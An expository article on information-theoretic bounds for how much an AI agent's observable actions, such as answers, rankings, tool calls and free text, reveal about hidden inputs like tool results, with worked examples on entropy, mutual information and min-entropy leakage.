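# How much an action reveals about a hidden input: information-theoretic bounds

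## What does it mean for an action to reveal a hidden input?

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much of a secret a system reveals through its observable behaviour. In standard examples, a login program that rejects a wrong password rules out one possible password, and the time a cipher takes can depend on its secret key. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) gives both examples and adds that preventing all leakage is often impractical. It is then useful to know how large the leak is, which is usually measured in bits.

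The same question applies to an agent that reads something in private and then acts where others can watch. Many such agents are now language models that send requests to a database, search engine or website, read the results and decide what to do next. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had such agents read a private fact about a user on one website and then carry out a task on another. In one scenario, the agent reads that the user belongs to a trade union, then registers the user for an event through either the union or a general option. The event site has no access to the membership list and logs only which option the agent clicked. Across six models, agents that had read a private fact clicked the option that matched it in 61.1% of sessions, although the user had told them not to disclose personal details.

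The question also arises when developers train agents on trajectories, which are records of a task's question, tool calls, tool results and answer. The usual practice is loss masking, in which the tool results stay in the training text but the model isn't trained to predict them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this rule non-negotiable because a model trained to predict tool results learns to invent them instead of calling the tool. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a method for training models to query databases, masks the returned rows so that the model learns how to inspect a database rather than memorise its contents. However, *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardly anyone has tested this convention. Other methods remove the hidden text altogether. Context distillation, as *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes it, trains a model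 to give without a prompt the answers it gave with one. All these methods keep the actions, which the agent chose in light of what it had read. Masking keeps slightly more, since a masked tool result is still part of the context for everything after it and so affects training "only indirectly through subsequent unmasked tokens" (*ACC*, 2026). In the clean case, the learner gets only the questions and actions.

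### One lookup, 1,024 records

In a small example, a lookup tool returns one of 1,024 records, each with equal probability. An agent reads the record and acts on it. An observer sees the question the agent had to answer and the agent's action, but not the record.

The hidden input, X, is the record. The visible context, C, is the question, which the agent and observer share. Suppose the question is "Does the record date from before 1950?" and 512 of the 1,024 records do. The action, A, is whatever the observer sees the agent do after reading the record. Here it is a "yes" or a "no", but in other tasks it could be a ranking, an essay or a further tool call. The agent may reason before it answers, but that reasoning is part of A only if the observer can read it. Providers of the most capable models typically hide the reasoning and expose only the actions, as Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues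 note in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026). The observer is anyone or anything that tries to infer X, including a model trained on the answers.

Real lookup tools are similar but larger. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained language models to query a database of 54.6 million facts instead of recalling them. They left the returned values out of the training loss so that the models would not memorise them.

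What connects X to A is the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action for each context and hidden input. For a fixed question one can write the policy as a table with a row for every record. An agent that reads dates correctly has this one, with identical rows grouped together:

| Record returned (X) | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| any of the 512 from before 1950 | 1 | 0 |
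| any of the 512 from 1950 or later | 0 | 1 |

Information theorists call such a table a channel, because X goes in and A comes out. Gaboardi and Stoughton's lecture slides, *Quantitative Information Flow*, define it the same way, with one row for each secret input, one column for each observable output, and every row adding up to 1.

The table makes one thing plain that is easy to miss when looking at a single answer. A "yes" reveals something about the record only because the agent would have answered "no" to other records. An agent that says "yes" to everything is right half the time and gives nothing away. Shahriar and colleagues draw this distinction with some care. In their terms a *leak* is a single session in which the agent's action matches the secret, and the match may be an accident of the agent's fixed preferences. A *side channel* exists only if the probabilities of the actions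 change with the secret. Writing S for the secret, O for the observed action and V for everything else the observing site has, they require that for some pair of secrets s and s′ and some action o

Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v).

In terms of the lookup example, at least two rows of the table differ. The 61.1% is a match rate, which cannot establish a channel on its own, so Shahriar and colleagues also rotate the secret among its possible values and run sessions in which the agent has read no secret.

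### Counting in bits

Two differing rows show that something gets through. To say how much, one needs a measure of uncertainty, and the standard one is entropy:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible values of X. For 1,024 equally likely records every term has the same logarithm and the sum comes to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. This is the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one record. Conditional entropy, H(X|C), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows C. The question about 1950 gives no hint as to which record the tool returned, so H(X|C) is still 10 bits.

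Now the agent answers "yes". The observer can discard the 512 later records, and 512 equally likely ones remain, which makes log₂ 512 = 9 bits. A "no" also leaves 9. The average uncertainty after the answer, H(X|A,C), is therefore 9 bits, and the difference is the mutual information between record and answer:

I(X;A|C) = H(X|C) − H(X|A,C) = 10 − 9 = 1 bit.

Gaboardi and Stoughton put the same definition of leakage into words as initial uncertainty minus remaining uncertainty.

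There is a second way to do the sum, and it is usually the easier one, because an agent tends to have far fewer possible actions than there are possible tool results:

I(X;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|X,C).

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to someone who knows only the question. It is 1 bit, because "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The second term measures how unpredictable the answer is to someone who also has the record. For this agent it is 0, so the result is again 1 bit. The two formulas must agree because both split the same joint uncertainty about the record and the answer, which is 10 bits whether we start with the record (10 + 0) or the answer (1 + 9).

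The second term begins to matter when the agent is unreliable. Suppose it gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whatever the record, so that the entries in the table become 0.9 and 0.1. "Yes" and "no" are still equally common, and H(A|C) is still 1 bit. But part of that variety is now noise:

H(A|X,C) = 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits.

If an agent is right nine times out of ten, its answer reveals about 0.531 bits of information about the record, little more than half of what a perfect agent's answer reveals.

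Mutual information is also an average over actions, and a single action can reveal much more than the average. If only 256 of the records were from before 1950, a "yes" would leave a quarter of the records and reveal 2 bits, while a "no" would leave 768 records and reveal about 0.415 bits. "Yes" comes up a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.811 bits, less than half of what a "yes" reveals.

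One can calculate all this exactly for a table with 1,024 rows and two columns, but nobody can write out the table for a language model reading a web page. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) penalizes mutual information between each agent's output and a sensitive variable during training, and has to estimate it with an additional neural network. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so if that network is poor, the measured leakage will be too small, whereas a privacy guarantee needs an upper bound on leakage.

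### What the observer knows beforehand

The "given C" in these formulas excludes information already available from the context. If the question were "Does this letter of March 1932 date from before 1950?", the answer would be "yes" for any record that fits the question, so H(A|C) would be 0 and the action would reveal nothing, however secret the letter's contents. If the context makes an early date 99% likely, a correct answer reveals about 0.08 bits on average. Shahriar and colleagues apply the same rule in their definition of a secret, which excludes any fact that the observing site could already work out from its own cookies, the request headers or the timing of the page load.

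Leakage depends on the observer's starting belief. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) describes the standard model, in which the observer starts with a probability for each possible secret (the prior), knows how the channel works, and revises those probabilities after seeing the output. But the observer's belief may be mistaken, or the observer may not know the policy.

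*Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (2012) discusses a measure that scores an observation by how much closer it brings the observer's belief to the truth, and finds that when the belief is mistaken, the flow can exceed the number of bits needed to store the secret. In the lookup example, if an observer wrongly gives the true record a probability of 1 in 4,096, seeing the record outright counts as 12 bits, even though the record is only 10 bits. The extra 2 bits come from correcting the observer's error. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) deals with such cases by keeping two distributions, one for what the adversary believes and another as the baseline for judging the adversary's guesses. Mutual information is simpler because it takes the observer's prior to be the true distribution of X given C, so it can never exceed H(X|C).

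Not knowing the policy, by contrast, reduces what an observer learns from an action. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) considers a defender who picks one of several channels. Leakage is smaller when the choice is hidden from the attacker than when it is visible. For example, the date-reading agent might privately roll a ten-sided die before each session and swap "yes" and "no" on a 1. For an observer who cannot see the die, the weighted average of the two tables is the unreliable agent's 0.9 and 0.1 table, which leaks 0.531 bits. Seeing the die would let the observer undo the swap and get the full bit.

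The usual assumption is that the observer knows the policy. An observer who has a correct prior but doesn't know the policy learns no more on average than one who knows both, so a limit that holds for the informed observer also holds for the uninformed one. The assumption is plausible for language models, since anyone who can run the same model on records of their own choosing can work out its policy one record at a time. It also accounts for information hidden in ordinary-looking output. A textbook passage that Gaboardi and Stoughton reproduce imagines a malicious program that is supposed to output a patient's state of residence and writes "Florida" or "FL" depending on whether the patient has diabetes. A casual reader would notice nothing, but an observer who knows the policy could infer the diagnosis.

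The convention assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, so the figure in bits is an upper bound on what a real observer can learn. The same passage gives the example of a secret 1,000-bit prime number p. A program that outputs p² and one that outputs p multiplied by another large random prime both determine p completely, so their outputs have the same mutual information with p, even though recovering p from the first takes only a square root and recovering it from the second requires factoring, which is hard.

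### What later processing can and cannot add

An observer who has a "yes" in hand will usually do something with it: combine it with the question, run statistics on it, perhaps train a model on it. The data-processing inequality states that none of this creates new information about the record. Let Z be anything that the observer computes from C and A alone, with or without random numbers of the observer's own. Then

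I(X;Z|C) ≤ I(X;A|C).

In the phrase of Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, "post-processing can only destroy information". The proof is short. One can split the information that A and Z jointly hold about X in two ways, by counting A first or by counting Z first:

I(X;A|C) + I(X;Z|A,C) = I(X;Z|C) + I(X;A|Z,C).

The observer made Z from A and C, so Z gives no further information about the hidden input once A and C are known, and the second term on the left is 0. Mutual information is never negative, so the last term on the right is at least 0. Dropping both terms gives the inequality.

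Applied to the lookup example, this means that an observer may write a thousand-page study on the strength of a single correct answer, and the study will hold at most 1 bit about which record the tool returned. Relabelling the answer loses nothing, provided the observer can reverse it. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare prove this by applying the inequality twice, once for the relabelling and once for its reversal. The same reasoning works for messages sent on purpose. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a designer who knows some quantity r\* and sends an agent a message M of k binary digits, from which the agent constructs its own version, r̂. Because r̂ depends on r\* only through M,

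k ≥ H(M) ≥ I(M; r̂) ≥ I(r\*; r̂),

and no cleverness on the agent's side can extract more about r\* than the message had room for. An action is a message in this sense, whether or not the agent means to send one, and so the form of the action (a yes, a ranking, a page of text) limits what anyone can learn from it, including a model trained on it.

The inequality limits what an observer can compute from the question and the answer alone. In the example of the agent with the private die, the observer might obtain a list of the sessions in which the agent swapped its answers. The list contains nothing about any record, yet it raises the information the observer can get from each answer from 0.531 bits to 1 bit. This does not violate the inequality, because the observer did not compute the list from the question and the answer. Any other information the observer might hold, such as an old log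 or a second agent's answer to the same question, has to be included in C before the bound is calculated.

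## How much can a single action carry?

An agent that can only click "yes" or "no" cannot pass on a whole database record in one click, whatever its policy. To put a number on that limit, one only has to count the actions open to the agent. The derivation starts from the formula

I(X;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|X,C).

The subtracted term is an entropy, and entropies are never negative, so the leak is at most H(A|C), the unpredictability of the action to someone who knows only the context. That unpredictability has a maximum of its own. With n possible actions it cannot exceed log₂ n bits, and it gets there only when all n are equally likely. To see why, recall that entropy is the average of log₂(1/p(a)). The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the average of 1/p(a), with each action weighted by its probability p(a), is at most n. Together the two steps give

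I(X;A|C) ≤ H(A|C) ≤ log₂ n.

The leak is also at most H(X|C), the observer's uncertainty about the record before the action, because mutual information equals H(X|C) − H(X|A,C). A ranking of ten items can carry up to 21.8 bits, but if all the agent has read is one of 1,024 equally likely records, its ranking can reveal no more than 10. With a larger database, the number of possible actions becomes the tighter limit. Identifying one entry among 54.6 million equally likely ones, the number of facts in the database of Zhao and colleagues, takes 25.7 bits, which is more than a ranking of ten items can carry.

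Many agents are close to deterministic. A fully deterministic agent always takes the same action when it sees the same context and record, so H(A|X,C) is 0 and the leak is exactly H(A|C). *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the example of a program that copies the last 5 binary digits of a 32-digit secret into its output. If all secrets are equally likely, the output has 32 equally likely values, so the program leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 unknown. Smith also warns against using the output's entropy to measure leakage when the program makes random choices. For example, an agent that ignores the record and tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions has H(A|C) = 1 bit but leaks nothing about the record.

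For a deterministic agent, someone who doesn't know how likely each record is can't improve on the log₂ n bound. The lecture slides *Quantitative Information Leakage* give such an agent's capacity, the most it can leak under any prior belief about the secret, as exactly the logarithm of the number of outputs. The date-reading agent leaked 0.811 bits on average when only 256 of the 1,024 records were from before 1950, but it would have leaked the full bit if those 256 records had come up half the time.

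### Choices and rankings

| Form of action | Number of possible actions | Most it can carry, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| one of four options | 4 | 2 |
| top three of ten, in no order | 120 | 6.9 |
| top three of ten, in order | 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 | 9.5 |
| any selection from ten items | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 10 |
| full ranking of ten items | 10! = 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| ten scores, each a whole number from 0 to 100 | 101¹⁰ | 66.6 |
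| tool call: one of 12 tools, a date in a year, an eight-word query | 12 × 365 × 100,000⁸ | 145 |
| text of 200 tokens | 100,000²⁰⁰ | 3,322 |

The last two rows assume a vocabulary of 100,000 words or tokens.

The count must include every action the observer can distinguish. A multiple-choice question with four options has five possible outcomes if the agent can also decline to answer, which raises the ceiling from 2 bits to 2.3. A button limits the agent to two actions, but an agent that types its answer might write "Yes", "yes", "Yes." or "Y", or use one of four matching ways to say no. These eight strings can carry up to 3 bits. If the agent's policy is to pick the spelling at random, the answer still leaks only the 1 bit about the date. If the spelling depends on the record, the answer can leak up to 3 bits. This is the same trick as choosing between "Florida" and "FL", and an operator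 can prevent it by converting every answer to a standard form before anyone sees it.

Putting three chosen items in order adds log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, because three items have six possible orders. Allowing ties in a full ranking of ten items raises the number of possible rankings to about 102 million and the upper bound to 26.6 bits.

A ranking reveals only the order of the scores behind it. Suppose a tool returns a relevance score between 0 and 1 for each of three documents, and the agent lists the documents from best to worst. Scores of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.12 produce the same list as scores of 0.51, 0.13 and 0.12. An observer who sees the list can rule out every other order but has no new evidence for choosing among sets of scores that share this one.

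The order can still change the score an observer expects a particular document to have. If a tool draws ten scores independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected score of any one document is 0.5 before the observer sees the order. Afterward, the expected score of the top document is about 0.91. The observer would have expected the largest of the ten scores to be about 0.91 even without seeing the order, and so has learned which document has that score but nothing about how large it is.

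An agent that lists every document scoring above 0.5 reveals something about the score values, because the length of the list shows how many documents scored above that threshold. An agent that prints the scores next to the ranking has changed the form of its action. If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, ten of them can carry up to 66.6 bits, about three times as much as the ranking alone.

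### Answers that are nearly always the same

All of these ceilings apply to the average leak, and a rare action can far exceed them.

Take 1,000 equally likely records, of which ten are from 1950 or later, and an agent that reads dates correctly. It answers "yes" to the question about 1950 in 99% of cases. A "yes" removes ten records out of a thousand, which is worth 0.0145 bits. A "no" leaves ten out of a thousand, which is worth log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The average is

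0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Quoting the average alone would mislead anyone whose record happened to be one of the ten.

Under a deterministic policy, an action with probability p reveals log₂(1/p) bits when it occurs. The lecture slides *ORIE 4742* call this the information content of an outcome, and they include a guessing game in which one player hides a submarine in a square of an 8 × 8 grid. The first shot reveals 6 bits if it hits and about 0.02 bits if it misses. With the lookup tool's 1,024 records, an agent that says "no" for one particular record and "yes" for all the others leaks 0.011 bits on average, but a "no" identifies the record and so reveals all 10 bits.

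Such events must be rare. An action that reveals at least k bits has a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ, and there are at most n such actions, so the chance of seeing any of them is no more than n/2ᵏ. For a yes-or-no answer, the chance of a 10-bit revelation is below 0.2%. An agent that answers a few questions is therefore unlikely to reveal this much in any one answer, but the bound allows it to happen many times over a million answers.

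A single action can also leave an observer less certain than before. *Quantitative Information Leakage* points out that entropy may rise after one observation, although its average over all possible observations cannot. Suppose the observer is 90% sure that the tool returned one particular record and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 1,023, which gives 1.47 bits of uncertainty. If the agent's answer rules out that record, the observer is left with 1,023 equally likely records, or about 10 bits of uncertainty. By the "before minus after" formula, the answer has revealed minus 8.5 bits.

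The observer gave that answer a probability of one in ten, so its information content is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The two ways of scoring a single answer agree when all records are equally likely, and their averages always agree (here both are 0.469 bits). Under an uneven prior, however, the two scores for one answer can differ, even in sign. Information content is the safer figure to report for single events because it is never negative and is large for surprising events.

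### Answers that are sometimes wrong

For an agent that sometimes misreads dates, write f for the error rate and h(f) for the entropy of an event with probability f. If both answers are equally common, the leak is

I(X;A|C) = 1 − h(f).

An error rate of 1% leaves 0.92 bits, 10% leaves 0.53, 25% leaves 0.19 and 50% leaves nothing. Even a 10% error rate thus removes nearly half of the information. Above 50%, the leak grows again. An agent that is wrong 90% of the time also leaks 0.53 bits, because an observer who knows the policy can invert its answers.

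Noise most reduces the information in rare answers. If the agent in the earlier example of 1,000 records, ten of them late, now errs one time in ten, it says "no" to nine of the late records and to 99 of the 990 early ones. Of its 108 "no" answers, 99 are therefore false alarms. An observer who sees a "no" should raise the probability that the record is late from 1% to 8.3%. That answer provides about 0.15 bits of information about the date, compared with 6.6 bits from the reliable agent's "no". The average leak falls from 0.08 bits to 0.025.

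That protection fails if the observer can ask the agent the same question about the same record many times, because independent errors average out.

### Free text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so a 200-token response can carry up to 3,322 bits. Identifying one of 1,024 records takes only 10 bits, so the count of possible actions is nearly useless as a safeguard for free text. Models also use far less than this maximum, since almost all possible token strings are gibberish.

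The text that an agent really writes has much lower entropy, and one can measure it a token at a time. The chain rule splits the leak into a sum:

I(X;A|C) = I(X;A₁|C) + I(X;A₂|C,A₁) + I(X;A₃|C,A₁,A₂) + …

Each token contributes only the information it adds given the context and all earlier tokens. The entropy H(A|C) follows the same rule.

Suppose the 1,024 records are numbered 0000 to 1023, and the agent always answers in the form "The record is number 0417", with one token for each digit. The opening words never change, so they carry 0 bits. The first digit carries only 0.16 bits, because 1,000 of the 1,024 numbers start with a zero. The next three digits carry 3.24, 3.28 and 3.32 bits. The total is 10 bits, so this five-word answer reveals the whole hidden input, which is the worst case. A 200-token essay that depends on the record only through whether it dates from before 1950 reveals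 1 bit. An answer's length is therefore a poor guide to how much it reveals.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how unpredictable a model's text is by its branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would be as hard to predict as the model's actual next token. The paper compares base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The further training typically reduced the branching factor two to five times, and at the first positions of an answer it sometimes reduced it from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits per token to 0.26. At 0.26 bits per token, 200 tokens would come to 53 bits instead of 3,322.

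*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) measured the entropy of whole answers, including the uncertainty about where an answer stops, by sampling 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. For the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, the entropy was about 156 bits, for answers whose average length works out to roughly 190 tokens. Gemma-3-12B's answers had an entropy of about 23 bits on coding problems but nearly 1,300 bits on story writing.

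Both studies held the whole prompt fixed, including any tool result, and measured how much the answer still varied. Their figures therefore measure H(A|X,C), the noise, and are neither the leakage nor a ceiling on it. The ceiling is H(A|C), which can be measured only by varying the hidden text while keeping the question the same. Gemma's coding answers hardly vary from run to run on one prompt, but they could still be completely different for every record it might have read. The less an answer varies for a given record, the closer the leakage comes to H(A|C).

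In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) varied the text by placing statements such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" in front of a question. They defined the question's susceptibility as the mutual information between statement and answer, given the question. With the statement as the hidden input, this is I(X;A|C). They note the same ceiling, since susceptibility reaches the entropy of the answer when the statement fully determines the answer. In the Pythia models they tested, susceptibility tended to be lower for well-known entities. This is expected, because when a model already has a firm answer, its reply reveals little about the statement.

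Du and colleagues replaced the full answer with the probabilities of its first token, because sampling many complete answers takes too much computation. By the chain rule, the first token leaks at most as much as the whole answer. This shortcut would give 0 bits for the agent that recites record numbers, since its first token is always "The". Measuring only the first token is fine for one-word replies, but it is badly misleading for answers that begin with a stock phrase.

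They also scored individual statements by how far each one moved the model's answer probabilities from their average. The average of this score over all statements is the susceptibility. The score ignores direction, so a statement that pushes the model towards the claimed answer can score the same as one that pushes it in another direction. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, replaced it with a measure of movement towards a chosen target, which suits the study of persuasion better. The original score still works for leakage, because an observer who knows the policy can exploit a shift in any direction.

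### Tool calls

When an agent reads one tool's result and then calls another tool, whoever runs the second tool observes that call. A call has several parts, and the chain rule lets us add up the limits on how much each can carry. The choice among 12 tools carries at most 3.6 bits, a date within a year at most 8.5, and a query of eight words from a vocabulary of 100,000 at most 133. The total is at most 145 bits, nearly all of it from the query.

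The sum of the ceilings is always a valid limit, but it is higher than necessary when one part depends on another. If only one of the 12 tools takes a date and the others take no input, there are 11 + 365 = 376 possible calls, so the ceiling is 8.6 bits, while adding the separate ceilings gives 12.1. Some fields carry no information even though they could hold many values. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.4 million search requests that agents had sent to a public research service, and found that the number of documents an agent requests hardly changes within a session. A field that never changes has an entropy of 0 for an observer who already knows the setting.

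Queries in these logs averaged 7.6 words in fact-seeking sessions and 12.7 in sessions that called for reasoning. Ning and colleagues replayed the searches to recover what the agents had read, and found that on average 54% of the words introduced by a new query had already appeared in results from earlier in the session. Some of this overlap must be coincidence, since texts on the same subject share vocabulary even when neither influenced the other. But it is hard to see how agents could use what they read to refine their searches without putting some of it into their next query. This reveals nothing new to the service that returned the results, but it might to a second service that receives the next query.

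*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to the same conclusion, although its hidden input was a user's personal profile, not a tool result. In its experiment, language models guessed 17 attributes of 1,000 invented users from the tool calls that agents made on their behalf. The models were right 18.0% of the time without seeing any calls, 14.5% when they saw the tools' names and documentation and the order of the calls, and 27.7% when they also saw the contents of the requests.

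An ideal observer can ignore extra information, so having it never hurts. The 14.5% score is below blind guessing, which shows that these particular guessers handled the tool names and call order badly, not that this information is harmless. The same reasoning applies to another result, in which adding the tools' replies to the requests lowered the success rate slightly, to 26.3%. The large gain from the requests is firmer evidence, because a real observer achieved it.

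Counting tools and arguments leaves out whether the agent made a call at all. If an agent looks up a hospital's opening hours only after reading a worrying test result, then the absence of a call is informative too, so "no call" should count as a thirteenth possible action alongside the 12 tools. The number of calls can also convey information. Over 90% of the multi-search sessions that Ning and colleagues examined had at most ten steps. An agent that can make zero to ten calls can convey up to 3.5 bits through the number alone, even if every call is identical.

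Some computer security tools that check programs for leaks ignored what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes, on the argument that a single run reveals at most one bit that way. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues show in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008) that this argument fails if the program produces output as it runs. For example, a program can print zeros one at a time until their number equals a secret number, and then hang. An observer can learn the secret by counting the zeros.

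Timing is the hardest part of an action to bound by counting, because the number of delays an observer can distinguish depends on the precision of their clock. In the search logs, 89% of the gaps between consecutive calls were under a minute. An observer who can time such a gap to the nearest second can distinguish about 60 delays, which carry at most 5.9 bits. Timing it to the nearest millisecond raises the limit to 15.9 bits, more than the limit for the choice of tool and the date together. Most of that variation is presumably noise from networks and busy servers, but some of it may carry information. Duan and colleagues cite earlier attacks that inferred an agent's prompts and its user's traits from which sites it contacted and when, and others that profiled users from encrypted traffic, where the observer cannot read the calls. An operator can reduce how much timing reveals by releasing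 calls at fixed intervals. If every call goes out on the minute and every session has the same number of calls, the bound only has to count the possible contents of the calls.

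## Which measure of leakage fits which worry?

An operator who knows that an agent leaks 2 bits per answer still doesn't know how likely an observer is to guess the record. If two systems have similar average leakage, the one with the lower average can be far more dangerous. Smith shows this with two short programs whose secret is an 8k-bit number, where k is at least 2 and every value is equally likely.

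The one-in-eight program outputs the whole secret if the secret is a multiple of 8, and outputs 1 otherwise. The last-digits program always outputs the last k + 1 digits of the secret.

Both are deterministic, so each leaks exactly the entropy of its output. The last-digits program has 2ᵏ⁺¹ equally likely outputs and leaks k + 1 bits. The one-in-eight program outputs 1 with a probability of 7/8, and each of the 2⁸ᵏ⁻³ multiples of 8 with a probability of 1/2⁸ᵏ. Its leakage is

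7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × 8k ≈ k + 0.169 bits.

The one-in-eight program therefore leaks less on average. But whenever its output is a multiple of 8, the observer knows the entire secret, so a guess succeeds slightly more than one time in eight. The last-digits program leaves 7k − 1 digits unknown, so a guess succeeds with probability 1/2⁷ᵏ⁻¹. For a 128-digit encryption key (k = 16), the one-in-eight program leaks 16.17 bits on average and the last-digits program leaks 17 bits. The chance of guessing the key is about 12.5% with the one-in-eight program and one in 2¹¹¹ with the last-digits program.

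Average leakage treats a one-in-eight chance of learning all 8k digits of a key as equal to learning k digits for certain. For someone who needs the whole key, the one-in-eight chance is far more useful, because k digits out of 8k are nearly useless.

The lookup tool with 1,024 records gives a smaller version of the same contrast. Suppose a *quoting agent* states the record's number if it is one of the 128 multiples of 8, and otherwise declines to answer. A *period agent* says which of four periods the record comes from, each containing 256 records. The quoting agent leaks 1.42 bits and the period agent leaks 2 bits. Yet an observer can correctly guess the record 12.6% of the time with the quoting agent, against 0.4% with the period agent.

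### Why measure a single guess?

Counting how many guesses an observer would need has the same problem as the average, because it also makes the program that gives the secret away one time in eight look safer. With k = 2, Smith's secret has 65,536 possible values, and finding it blindly takes about 32,769 guesses on average. The one-in-eight program lowers that to about 25,089, and the last-digits program lowers it to about 4,097.

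Issa and Wagner (2015), in *Measuring Secrecy by the Probability of a Successful Guess*, construct an encryption scheme that is optimal when measured by the expected number of guesses an eavesdropper needs, even though the eavesdropper will probably find the message on the first try. The scheme encrypts only a rare class of messages and sends all the others unencrypted. The rare messages take so many guesses that they dominate the average.

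Another possible measure is the share of the secret that an observer gets wrong. Issa and Wagner describe a sender who tosses a coin to decide whether to transmit a string of binary digits unchanged or with every digit flipped. An observer who doesn't know the result of the toss will get half the digits wrong on average, as if there had been no message. But the message leaves only two possible strings, so the observer has an even chance of guessing the whole string. Mutual information is high here, at 9 of the 10 bits for a ten-digit binary record number.

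Issa and Wagner measure secrecy by the probability that one guess succeeds. They point out that an eavesdropper often cannot check a guess, and that systems which do allow checking usually tolerate only a few wrong attempts. A bound on the success of one guess also limits the success of several because, as Smith notes, m guesses succeed with at most m times the probability of the best single guess.

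### Vulnerability and min-entropy leakage

Smith calls the probability of the best single guess the *vulnerability* of the secret. Before the action it is the probability of the likeliest record:

V(X) = max over x of p(x).

Once the agent has acted, the observer can choose a different guess for each action. The probability of success, averaged over actions, is

V(X|A) = Σₐ max over x of p(x) p(a|x).

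The visible context is fixed here, which is why C doesn't appear. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the action raises the chance of success:

log₂ [V(X|A) / V(X)].

Vulnerability can be high even when entropy is also high. Suppose an observer gives one record a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly over 2¹⁰⁰ others. The entropy is 51 bits, but the observer's first guess is right half the time.

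For a deterministic agent and K equally likely records, each possible action adds exactly 1/K to V(X|A), the chance of guessing the record correctly after seeing the action. An agent with n possible actions therefore raises that chance from 1/K to n/K, and its min-entropy leakage is log₂ n. By this measure, Smith's one-in-eight program leaks about 8k − 3 bits and the last-digits program leaks k + 1, so the measure correctly ranks the one-in-eight program as more vulnerable to a guess. The quoting agent has 129 possible actions and leaks 7.0 bits, while the period agent leaks 2.

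The calculation also works for unreliable agents. If the date-reading agent is wrong one time in ten, the most likely record for either answer produces that answer with probability 0.9. The chance of guessing the record from the answer is then 1.8/1,024. The min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, which is more than the 0.53 bits of mutual information.

In the deterministic case, the measure depends only on the number of actions, so it misses some differences between agents. An agent that says "no" for one record and "yes" for all the others leaks 1 bit, just like the agent that divides the records in half at 1950. Both raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/1,024 to 2/1,024. Smith gives the same example with passwords, and observes that once the observer can repeat the test, testing one password at a time reveals far less than halving the range.

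Min-entropy leakage can also be zero when the action is informative. Suppose again that the observer is 90% sure of one record, which dates from before 1950. If the unreliable agent says "no", the observer's confidence falls to 64%, but that record is still the best guess, as it would be after a "yes". The action never changes the guess, so it doesn't improve the observer's chance of guessing correctly, although the mutual information is about 0.12 bits.

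### Partial guesses, several tries and penalties

An observer might care about only part of the record. In an election example from Smith's paper, each voter chooses between two candidates at random, and officials publish only one candidate's total. With six voters there are 64 possible sets of votes and seven possible totals, so the total raises the chance of guessing every vote correctly from 1/64 to 7/64, a min-entropy leakage of 2.8 bits. A neighbour who wants to know how one person voted gains much less, since the chance of guessing correctly rises from 50% to 65.6%.

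A more general measure, g-leakage, covers both cases by stating what the observer is after. A *gain function* g(w, x) gives the reward for making guess w when the hidden input is x. The observer's best expected reward before the action is

V_g(X) = max over w of Σₓ p(x) g(w, x),

and the best expected reward after it is

V_g(X|A) = Σₐ max over w of Σₓ p(x) p(a|x) g(w, x).

The g-leakage is log₂ of the guesser's best expected reward after seeing the action divided by the best expected reward before seeing it. If the reward is 1 for an exact guess and 0 for anything else, g-leakage reduces to min-entropy leakage. For the neighbour, the reward is 1 for naming one person's vote correctly, and the g-leakage is log₂(0.656/0.5), or 0.39 bits. Other reward functions can give partial credit for near misses, or let the guesser name several candidates and give the reward if the secret is among them.

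The reward matters when an attacker with one guess is almost equally likely to succeed against either of two systems. Smith compares the one-in-eight program with a program that always reveals everything except the last three bits, and their min-entropy leakage is almost identical. An attacker with eight tries would prefer the second program, because eight tries are always enough to find the missing bits. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the one-in-eight program is more useful, because the attacker can wait until the output is a multiple of 8 and then guess with certainty.

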